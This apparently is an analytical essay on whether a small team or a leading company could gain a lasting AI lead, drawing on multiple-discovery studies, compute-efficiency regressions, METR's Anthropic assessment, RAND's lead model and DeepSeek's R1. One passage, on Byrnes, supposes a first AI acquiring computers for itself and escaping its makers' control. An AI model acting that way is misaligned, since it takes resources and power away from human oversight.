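*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested Merton's theory on more than 40 million journal articles. It looked for papers that had independently displaced the same older work, and took this as a sign that they served the same function. Breakthroughs do tend to be multiple discoveries, which supports Merton's main argument. However, Merton had modelled the number of discoverers with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that every discovery has the same average number of independent finders. The paper instead found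 a long tail, in which some breakthroughs have far more finders than that distribution predicts, so no single value of *L* is likely to fit all ideas.

Studies of ordinary research give much lower rates. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists usually deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have done the same work. Teams had duplicated each other's work on 2.9% of proteins. For US patents, the number of formal disputes over who invented something first implies a rate of about 0.02%.

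If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, and the original discoverer gives up, there is a better than even chance that nobody will publish it in the next 20 years. Clancy thinks this is probably true of most papers and patents, but not of the most important ones, because they attract more people. He guesses that the rate for an important paper might be 10% a year, though he hasn't measured it. At that rate, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in 20 years would be 12%.

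The yearly rate of rediscovery may be even higher than 10% for a problem that everyone recognises as important. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If rediscovery rose in the same proportion, a rate of 2.5% a year would become about 1.25 rediscoveries a year, and the average head start would be about ten months.

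Wars are a closer parallel to a team that keeps its work secret, because they separate scientists who would otherwise read each other's papers. The First World War delayed the exchange of journals between enemy countries by more than a year. One study that Clancy describes found that the two sides' research topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union also developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked every American who might know the answer. When contact became easier, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

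Clancy concludes that several people are likely to find an idea if its importance is clear in advance. The ideas that might otherwise go undiscovered for decades are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

An improvement that thousands of AI researchers are already trying to make would probably give the team that found it a lead of months. An idea from a neglected line of research could give a lead of years, but only while nobody outside the team knew what it could do. Once the team showed an impressive result, many more people would see that the idea was important and look for it.

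The missing idea might already be public. Merton noted that scientists often overlook a published finding until somebody rediscovers it. He also thought that one scientific genius could be equivalent to many other scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. A few exceptional people might therefore find ideas as quickly as a much larger group. Bostrom's model leaves out this possibility because it treats researchers as identical.

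### Byrnes's case for a cheap new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most developed recent argument that a small team can win. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does. He expects a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, nicknamed "foom", but does not think language models will make that jump, however much developers enlarge or refine them.

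Byrnes thinks there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet, and takes the brain as proof that it exists. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program with comparable abilities.

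Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could be trained from scratch on about one graphics chip from a gaming computer. Elsewhere he estimates it would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, his reference point, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10^22. One reader of the post estimated that 3 × 10^23 calculations, roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

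His other main claim is that very little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. He suggests 0 to 30 person-years, which fifteen people could complete within two years. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years.

Byrnes attributes this to how language models learn. They imitate human writing, so they become useful early, but he expects them to struggle to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it from there to well above human level takes little further research. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from doing anything that language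 models can't, so its developers would have solved nearly all the problems by the time it looked impressive.

If Byrnes is right, a small team would have both advantages it needs. Few rivals would be looking for the idea, because the approach would seem unpromising until shortly before it succeeded, and the team could use the idea without a data centre. Nor would it need the ideas about language models that leading companies keep secret.

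The same assumptions make a long lead hard to keep. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such an AI once the method was known. He also thinks progress towards it depends on researchers who experiment with small models and put their papers and code online, so much of the necessary knowledge would already be public. He thinks a group with excellent secrecy and a large lead might manage to slow down for months, but doubts it could for years.

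Byrnes nevertheless expects the first such AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could go from practically useless to far better than any human within two years, or much less, and use the first computers it acquired to acquire more. But he doubts that its makers would know how to control it, so the team that found the idea might not benefit.

### Would the first version be cheap?

Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a profitable method if it existed. He accepts that inventions of this kind are rare, but names some that could have come much earlier, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a problem can resist a great deal of effort and still turn out to have a simple solution.

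The more serious objections concern what happens before the method is complete. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, expects people to build worse versions of the new AI first. Such a version might need 1,000 times more computing power than a brain uses in a lifetime, but companies with large data centres could still run it. He therefore expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

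Greenblatt agrees that a method can have a simple core, but denies that this makes it quick to perfect. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how a modern language model works, even though such models took many years of research to develop. He also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. By his estimate, a Go program needs about 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. That increase is modest for a large company but large for a team with a few chips.

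Another reader argued that evolution improves things step by step, so the brain probably combines many innovations that were each useful on their own. If there were 20, researchers might find a few, build an AI of roughly human ability, and still have a lot of work left.

In Bostrom's model, with *ry* still at 0.1 and 20 ideas to find in secret, a group of ten would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000, while a group of 50 would have a chance of 87%. A small team could then realistically win only if others published most of the ideas along the way, and its rivals could use those too.

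One participant answered that people who copy a finished design may not get its parts working in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece, for example, may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly replied that a partial copy of the brain would do little that existing AI can't. He also doubted that adding imitation of human text would help, since a person who repeated whatever others said would probably learn less.

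Greenblatt's objection seems stronger. The brain shows that an efficient learning method is possible, but gives little reason to think that the first version will be equally efficient. If it isn't, the companies with the most computing power can use it first, even if a small team discovers it. Byrnes's case for a small team therefore depends on his low estimate of the computing power needed, which he supports mainly with his views about how the brain works.

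### New laboratories that bet on new ideas

The argument has attracted investors as well as theorists. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 overview of new AI designs, reports that Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has staked $1.03 billion on the view that today's language models are fundamentally wrong. It also notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another laboratory, speaks of an "age of research". LeCun's sum would pay for about 5,000 training runs at $200,000 each, so a laboratory with that much money is very different from the small team in Bostrom's model.

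DeepSeek's R1 is a better example of fast copying than of a smaller company winning on ideas, because it followed OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker expects clever algorithms to become more important as extra computing power brings smaller gains. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog article about her argument, suggests that this could allow people who could not afford to compete on hardware to return to the field. It also notes that industrial labs have stopped publishing in order to protect their commercial advantage, which leaves newcomers with more to rediscover.

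Alexander doubts that newcomers would be alone in pursuing new approaches. In 2026 language models still seemed to improve with scale, so leading companies had little reason to risk a new approach. If the gains stopped, he expects those companies to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already knew about, then continue scaling with whichever worked. He estimates a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, using the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has already lasted.

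Also, AI systems rather than people may find the missing idea. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like programming software, rather than become researchers themselves. But if AI systems can do the searching, the number of researchers in Bostrom's model becomes the number of AI systems a developer can afford to run. A team of three could then search as fast as a large company only if it had as much computing power.

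## The case that advantages in computing power and AI-run research compound

If AI systems take over the search for new ideas, the developers that can run the most systems will probably find the most ideas. Bostrom has remarked that developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, which would also favour the owners of hardware. A published idea is free to everyone, but a company with ten times as many chips can use it to train a much larger model. Some people expect this advantage to grow by itself, because better AI speeds up research and earns money for more chips, and both lead to better AI.

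### Entering late with a large budget

The company that did the early research won't necessarily have the most computing power. A government could wait until public results showed how to build the system it wanted, then outspend everyone else. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes a "runway" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The runway begins once researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, at which point a massively funded engineering project could finish the work within several years.

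Money helps only when people know how to divide up the remaining work. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. By 1942 physicists had a list of separate problems, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, that different teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas describe such a problem as having a large "surface area". Papers that turn a vague goal into a list of engineering tasks enlarge the surface area for everyone, including well-funded newcomers.

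The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year at their peak, a share that would have been about $80 billion in 2020. Levin and Maas thought that only a few of the richest states could pay for an AI project of that kind. At the time, no AI laboratory had secured a few billion dollars a year. Private spending has since grown much larger. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at about $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. That total covers many companies and much besides AI, but it suggests that the private sector can afford projects that Levin and Maas thought only governments could.

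They also suggested that a sudden rise in a laboratory's funding would be a sign that the runway had begun, since it would mean that people had found ways to use the money. By that test, the runway has probably begun, and a state that entered now would be competing with companies that are already investing heavily. It would need far more than $80 billion a year to overtake them quickly.

A late entrant could also misjudge when to start. From 1983 to 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on a programme that aimed at something like AGI, when researchers had only a primitive idea of what AGI would require. Results might also stop being published. Levin and Maas expected states to change their attitude to openness abruptly once they saw a runway, because each would reason that if it could sprint, so could its rivals. The last steps would then be the least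 likely to be published. And if only one unpredictable idea is missing, as in a hardware overhang, a late entrant has no list of tasks to spend money on.

### What made 809 language models better

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures how much computing power has mattered compared with ideas. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The data include each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions in many subjects, and an estimate of its training compute based on the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

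They then fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%, or a score of 90% to about 95%. The period effect covers progress that all developers shared. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is how much better or worse a company's models do than others with the same compute and release period. The remainder is specific to each model.

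Mertens and colleagues then expressed each effect as an equivalent amount of compute. Models from the last part of the period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models trained with the same compute in the first part. A tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 0.79, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. By the same calculation, Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient.

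These factors are large, but compute grew far more. The table compares the best models at the start and end of the data, and does the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%.

| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| From | Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Flan-UL2 (Google) |
| To | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Minitron 4B (Nvidia) |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
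| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
| Log-odds gained from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Compute alone would have produced more than all of the improvement in the best model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That share rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5. For the small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and public and private methods contributed about equally. When the comparison includes small developers, the cut is nearly 8,000-fold.

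The data therefore suggest that leaders have an advantage at the frontier, but that followers can match older capabilities more easily. If a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has only a hundredth of its compute, the equation gives the follower a score of about 54% when the leader scores 85%. Publishing more methods would raise both scores but leave the difference in log-odds unchanged, so the follower can't close the gap with ideas that the leader also uses. To match what the leader could do two years earlier, however, the follower may need only a fiftieth of the compute the leader used then.

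Even that comparison may make the follower look slightly better than it is. Mertens and colleagues mention stronger "teacher" models as one possible source of a company's efficiency. Somebody must still pay to train a large model first, and the small model's total does not include the computation used to train its teacher.

### How far to trust the figure for compute

The 5,000-fold rise probably overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier, because it is measured from Llama 2, which came out four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Byrnes used an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 calculations for GPT-4, 25 times as many as for Llama 2. On that estimate, compute rose about 200-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which adds 1.8 in log-odds. Compute still contributes more than twice as much as shared progress, but its advantage is much smaller than in the published comparison.

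The figures for large closed models are also outsiders' estimates, because the developers don't publish them. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose figures were estimated, compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

The estimated developer effects are least certain for the leading companies, which matter most here. The coefficients imply that OpenAI's models are about 10 times as efficient as those of small developers, and Anthropic's about 9 times. However, the standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients, so the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a huge one. The study therefore can't rule out that the leading companies' secrets are important.

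Mertens and colleagues mainly used one benchmark. They got similar results with a test of difficult mathematics, although shared progress there had the same effect as using 11 times as much compute, rather than 7.5 times. They also left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten they had found, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so compute's share of frontier progress may well have changed.

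Another limitation is that the equation counts only the computation used to train each model. Companies also use chips for experiments, through which they find many of their more efficient methods. Some of what looks like secret know-how may therefore result from having more computing power. AI systems that do research make this more likely because they also need chips.

### Research with AI at Anthropic

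The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from an assessment of a single company. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after its staff spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data.

In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that Anthropic's survey of its staff about AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

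METR had access to much more information for the new assessment. Its sources included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with important staff, according to the list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

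METR's main measure was an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that one year had brought as much progress on benchmarks as the previous two.

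METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. People still directed the work and mainly used AI as an assistant. METR saw some signs that AI systems working on their own would soon contribute more.

Anthropic's staff estimated that AI helped them much more than the overall doubling would suggest. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

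Such reports probably exaggerate AI's contribution to progress. METR's notes on a May 2026 usage survey explain that people with a fast assistant take on extra tasks that AI does well but that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who produces 12 charts in the time one used to take has not necessarily learned 12 times as much. But AI can also enable valuable work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, which a simple measure of speed doesn't count.

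uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening, lists reasons METR's overall estimate could be too high or too low. It would be too high if METR gave too little weight to human contributions, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to unusually slow progress at Anthropic before October 2025. It would be too low if growth had sped up again very recently, or if the index missed some of the models' practical effects.

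### What Anthropic confirmed and what it withheld

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on the day METR published its conclusions that many of them matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

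Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

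McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to be secretive in this way, and here the secrecy covers research methods as well as finished ideas. But it did become public that the pace had doubled and that training compute was not the reason. A rival now knows that it might get a similar gain by reorganising its research around AI, even if it has to work out how.

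### When faster research lengthens a lead

A leader's lead in time grows only if AI speeds up the follower's research less than it sped up the leader's at the same point. A follower that is six months behind and gets the same speedup when it reaches that point stays six months behind, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on a motorway ramp. If AI doubled the leader's pace and the follower never sped up, the follower would be 18 months behind after a year. A shortage of chips could also widen the gap, though by less, since a company that can run only a tenth as many AI researchers will probably gain less from them.

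AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When Todd wrote in 2026, it was growing about eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. A company whose AI improves fastest may therefore also be able to increase its computing power fastest, and a follower with the same methods would still have to buy its own computing power.

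### RAND's model of a lead that sustains itself

In a RAND report, Sytsma models this combination of research, sales and hardware mathematically, using two economic blocs, each a country or a group of countries, instead of two companies. The model assumes that AI can do any work that people can, and that people can deploy it reliably. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens through the ordinary working of the economy until no policy would let the follower restore the balance.

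The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in the hardware available to run it. In some versions it also tracks general capital, such as factories. Sytsma gives the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and then lets it fade. If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens next:

- growth of the quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap
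- growth of the use gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × use gap

The number *a* is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than knowledge spreads. The number *d* is negative because the follower adopts AI too. The numbers *b* and *c* represent a "flywheel", in which developers learn from wider use how to improve AI, and better AI encourages wider use. The gaps close only if *a* + *d* is negative and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*.

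Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other were zero. Their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller, so the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is larger, so the gaps widen. A lead can therefore sustain itself even though rivals keep copying and AI does not directly speed up AI research.

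When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its chips can run. This limits the leader at first, but it can spend its extra income on more hardware. The strength of this reinvestment is *m*, and *h* is the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself, which is negative if the follower catches up. If investment responds quickly to income, the lead can sustain itself when *b* × *m* is greater than *a* × (*h* + *m*). With *a* and *h* at −0.2 and *m* at 0.1, *b* must be above 0.2. If *m* is only 0.01, *b* must be above 3.8, and Sytsma never considers values above 1, so a leader that reinvests this little will lose its advantage.

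Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values for these numbers. In about 21% of them, conditions favoured the follower catching up. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead also sustained itself, but much more slowly, and the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start hardly affected how often the follower caught up, but it made a 100-fold gap more common.

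These percentages are not probabilities for the real world, because they depend mostly on whether *a* is positive, which the simulation can't determine. A positive *a* means that better AI directly widens the quality gap. Sytsma drew *a* from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the draws were positive. Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive *a* reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. As a result, *a* was positive in 96% of the runs that reached that gap.

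Sytsma calculated the upper limit of 0.5 from a forecast that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma also assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the leader's gain would remain after others had copied what they could. If only a twentieth remained, the same calculation would give about 0.1. Publication, leaks and copying therefore affect the most important number in the model.

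The model also assumes that a larger gap doesn't make copying proportionally easier. Sytsma notes that if it did, a runaway lead would level off at a very large size. That seems more realistic, since a follower far behind has more to learn from public sources.

Sytsma also tested how much rivals could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measures, which combined tight controls on chips with limits on the leader's ability to expand its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where *a* was negative but only 12% of those where it was positive. Earlier action worked better, so a follower that waits for proof of a runaway lead may act too late.

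### Diminishing returns and scarce chips

Research will not keep accelerating if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes AI researchers twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, it arrives in 1.5 times the time and progress slows down.

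METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, partly because of such diminishing returns. After seeing the internal data, they found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, data or compute for the next 12 months. They were not confident about this, because their view of the obstacles had changed several times as they received more detail. Anthropic removed the analysis of specific obstacles from the public version, so other researchers can't judge how strong the evidence is.

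AI researchers also have to wait for experiments. Suppose people take two days to write the code for a project, and chips then take eight days to run the tests. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes eight days instead of ten, so the company works only 1.25 times as fast. To speed up further, it must choose better experiments or buy more chips.

Anthropic's figures on code show how hard it is to measure such limits. The company reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. Kwa, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this meant AI had more than doubled what individual researchers achieved, though others at METR disagreed. One participant in the discussion pointed out that if people had spent half their time on other work, all of it essential, even unlimited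 coding speed would only have doubled the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase suggests that other work limits output less strictly than this, or that much of the new code is not very useful. Another participant favoured the second explanation and described teams that could test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

The shortage of chips is a good reason to expect AI progress to accelerate more slowly, but it doesn't help followers much. If every company has to wait for experiments to run, the company with the most chips waits least. The shortage therefore weakens the case for a sudden takeoff but strengthens the case that computing power decides who leads.

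### Followers have AI researchers too

Followers can also use AI for research. They can pay for closed models, subject to the owners' restrictions, or download models such as Kimi K3. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is pursuing automated research. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. If several companies get similar help from AI, all of them speed up and none gains much on the others. METR's finding that one company has doubled its pace does not show that its lead has grown, because METR did not measure the others in the same way.

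A follower outside the leading group usually works with older AI. METR learned of three Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026 but were still unreleased. If staff reports are roughly right about how much models help relative to one another, the best of these three helped researchers twice as much as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. Access to the newest model could therefore be an advantage, though a smaller one than the reports suggest, because the pace of progress only doubled while reported productivity rose 12-fold.

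However, a follower's task is easier because it knows which results are possible and often how others achieved them. AI agents that can reproduce published work would help it most. A leader might also lose time by choosing to delay its next model. Older AI may then be good enough for a follower with plenty of chips. A follower with few chips is in a worse position, because it can download a model capable of AI research but lacks the chips to run many copies or carry out the experiments they propose.

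## The case that rivals soon copy any published advance

A developer without the newest AI or the most chips can still catch up if copying is much easier than inventing. Some people think copying is so easy that no lead can last. When a company sells a product, its rivals learn that the product is possible and can study how it behaves. They can also hire people who worked on it and skip most of the failed experiments. Many rivals try at once, so the first good copy appears as soon as the quickest succeeds. The leader may stay ahead by inventing something else, but each advance gives it only a brief advantage.

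### The "no moat" memo

The best-known statement of this view is an internal Google memo from April 2023. In it, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection against competitors, according to Fortune (2023). The memo leaked in May, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published its text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, although they disagreed with it.

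Sernau thought the real competition came from the hobbyists and academics working with LLaMA, a language model whose weights had leaked from Meta on 3 March 2023. By 13 March, people could adapt it within hours on a single gaming chip. Within another week, several universities had released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train and supposedly matched Google's chatbot Bard. In April, Berkeley researchers spent $100 training Koala. More than half the time, users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

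A method called low-rank adaptation lets developers adapt a model by training far fewer numbers. Suppose one part of the model is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. Developers train two thin tables, of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, and multiply them to get the change to the original weights. The thin tables contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. People can also share these tables as small files and add one improvement on top of another.

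Sernau did not expect secrecy to help. Google's researchers regularly left for other companies, so he assumed competitors knew whatever Google knew. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and learn from what outsiders did with them, as Meta now could with LLaMA. Techyes reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

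The memo's evidence was weaker than it looked. Most of the cheap models were adapted from weights that Meta had paid to train, and making a model from scratch was still expensive. Vicuna was also trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The claims of equality relied on users' impressions or another AI model's ratings, and Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation suspect.

Better models have since revived the argument. Swift (2026), in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, advises universities against exclusive contracts with AI companies because open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind. But Swift reports that open models account for 29% of usage and less than 4% of spending on one large commercial service that offers many models. Copying may therefore limit a leader's technical advantage without reducing the income it uses to buy more chips.

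Some apparent copies are parallel work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and within a week the Chinese company Z.ai released a similar model, GLM-5, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. Nobody could have copied and trained such a model in a week, so Z.ai must have been working on it already. However, Tunguz (2026) notes in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* that open-weight models have repeatedly matched closed ones in user ratings since 2023 but have never taken a material lead. We would expect this if much of their progress came from copying, since a copier needs somebody else to go first.

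### Knowing that it works: o1 and R1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) but did not publish the method. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that OpenAI also hid the model's reasoning steps from users. Other researchers tried to get the same results with search algorithms or several cooperating models. In January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability, and explained how it had trained the model.

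The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is fairly simple. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt then gets a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to check and correct its own work.

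DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and another 80 hours to train R1. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total was $294,000, including the cost of creating some of the training data. DeepSeek had also spent about $6 million on the underlying language model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither figure includes salaries, and the $294,000 leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek's paper credits 18 core contributors and well over 100 others.

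R1 could not use a search engine or calculator, sometimes mixed languages, and was hardly better at software engineering than the model DeepSeek had started from. According to the dates in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had already presented o3, o1's successor, a month before R1 appeared.

The copy also took more work than the four months suggest. DeepSeek already had a strong language model, and members of its team had invented the scoring method for earlier work on mathematics. Cohen and Levinthal called this kind of preparation absorptive capacity. A company that had it needed only the news that reasoning models worked to build one of its own.

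### The cheap reproductions of 2025

After DeepSeek published its method, much smaller groups could reproduce parts of it. Within days, six researchers released *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero to a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained the model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The training cost less than $30, according to The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*. The experiment confirmed that the method worked, but the model had learned only one game, and Pan said that testing the method on general reasoning would take far more computing power.

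In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They dropped badly formatted questions and those that ordinary models could already solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas. Training an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed for chip time. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

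They also made the finished model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to recheck its answer. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before the extra training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
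| s1 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI's early version) | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

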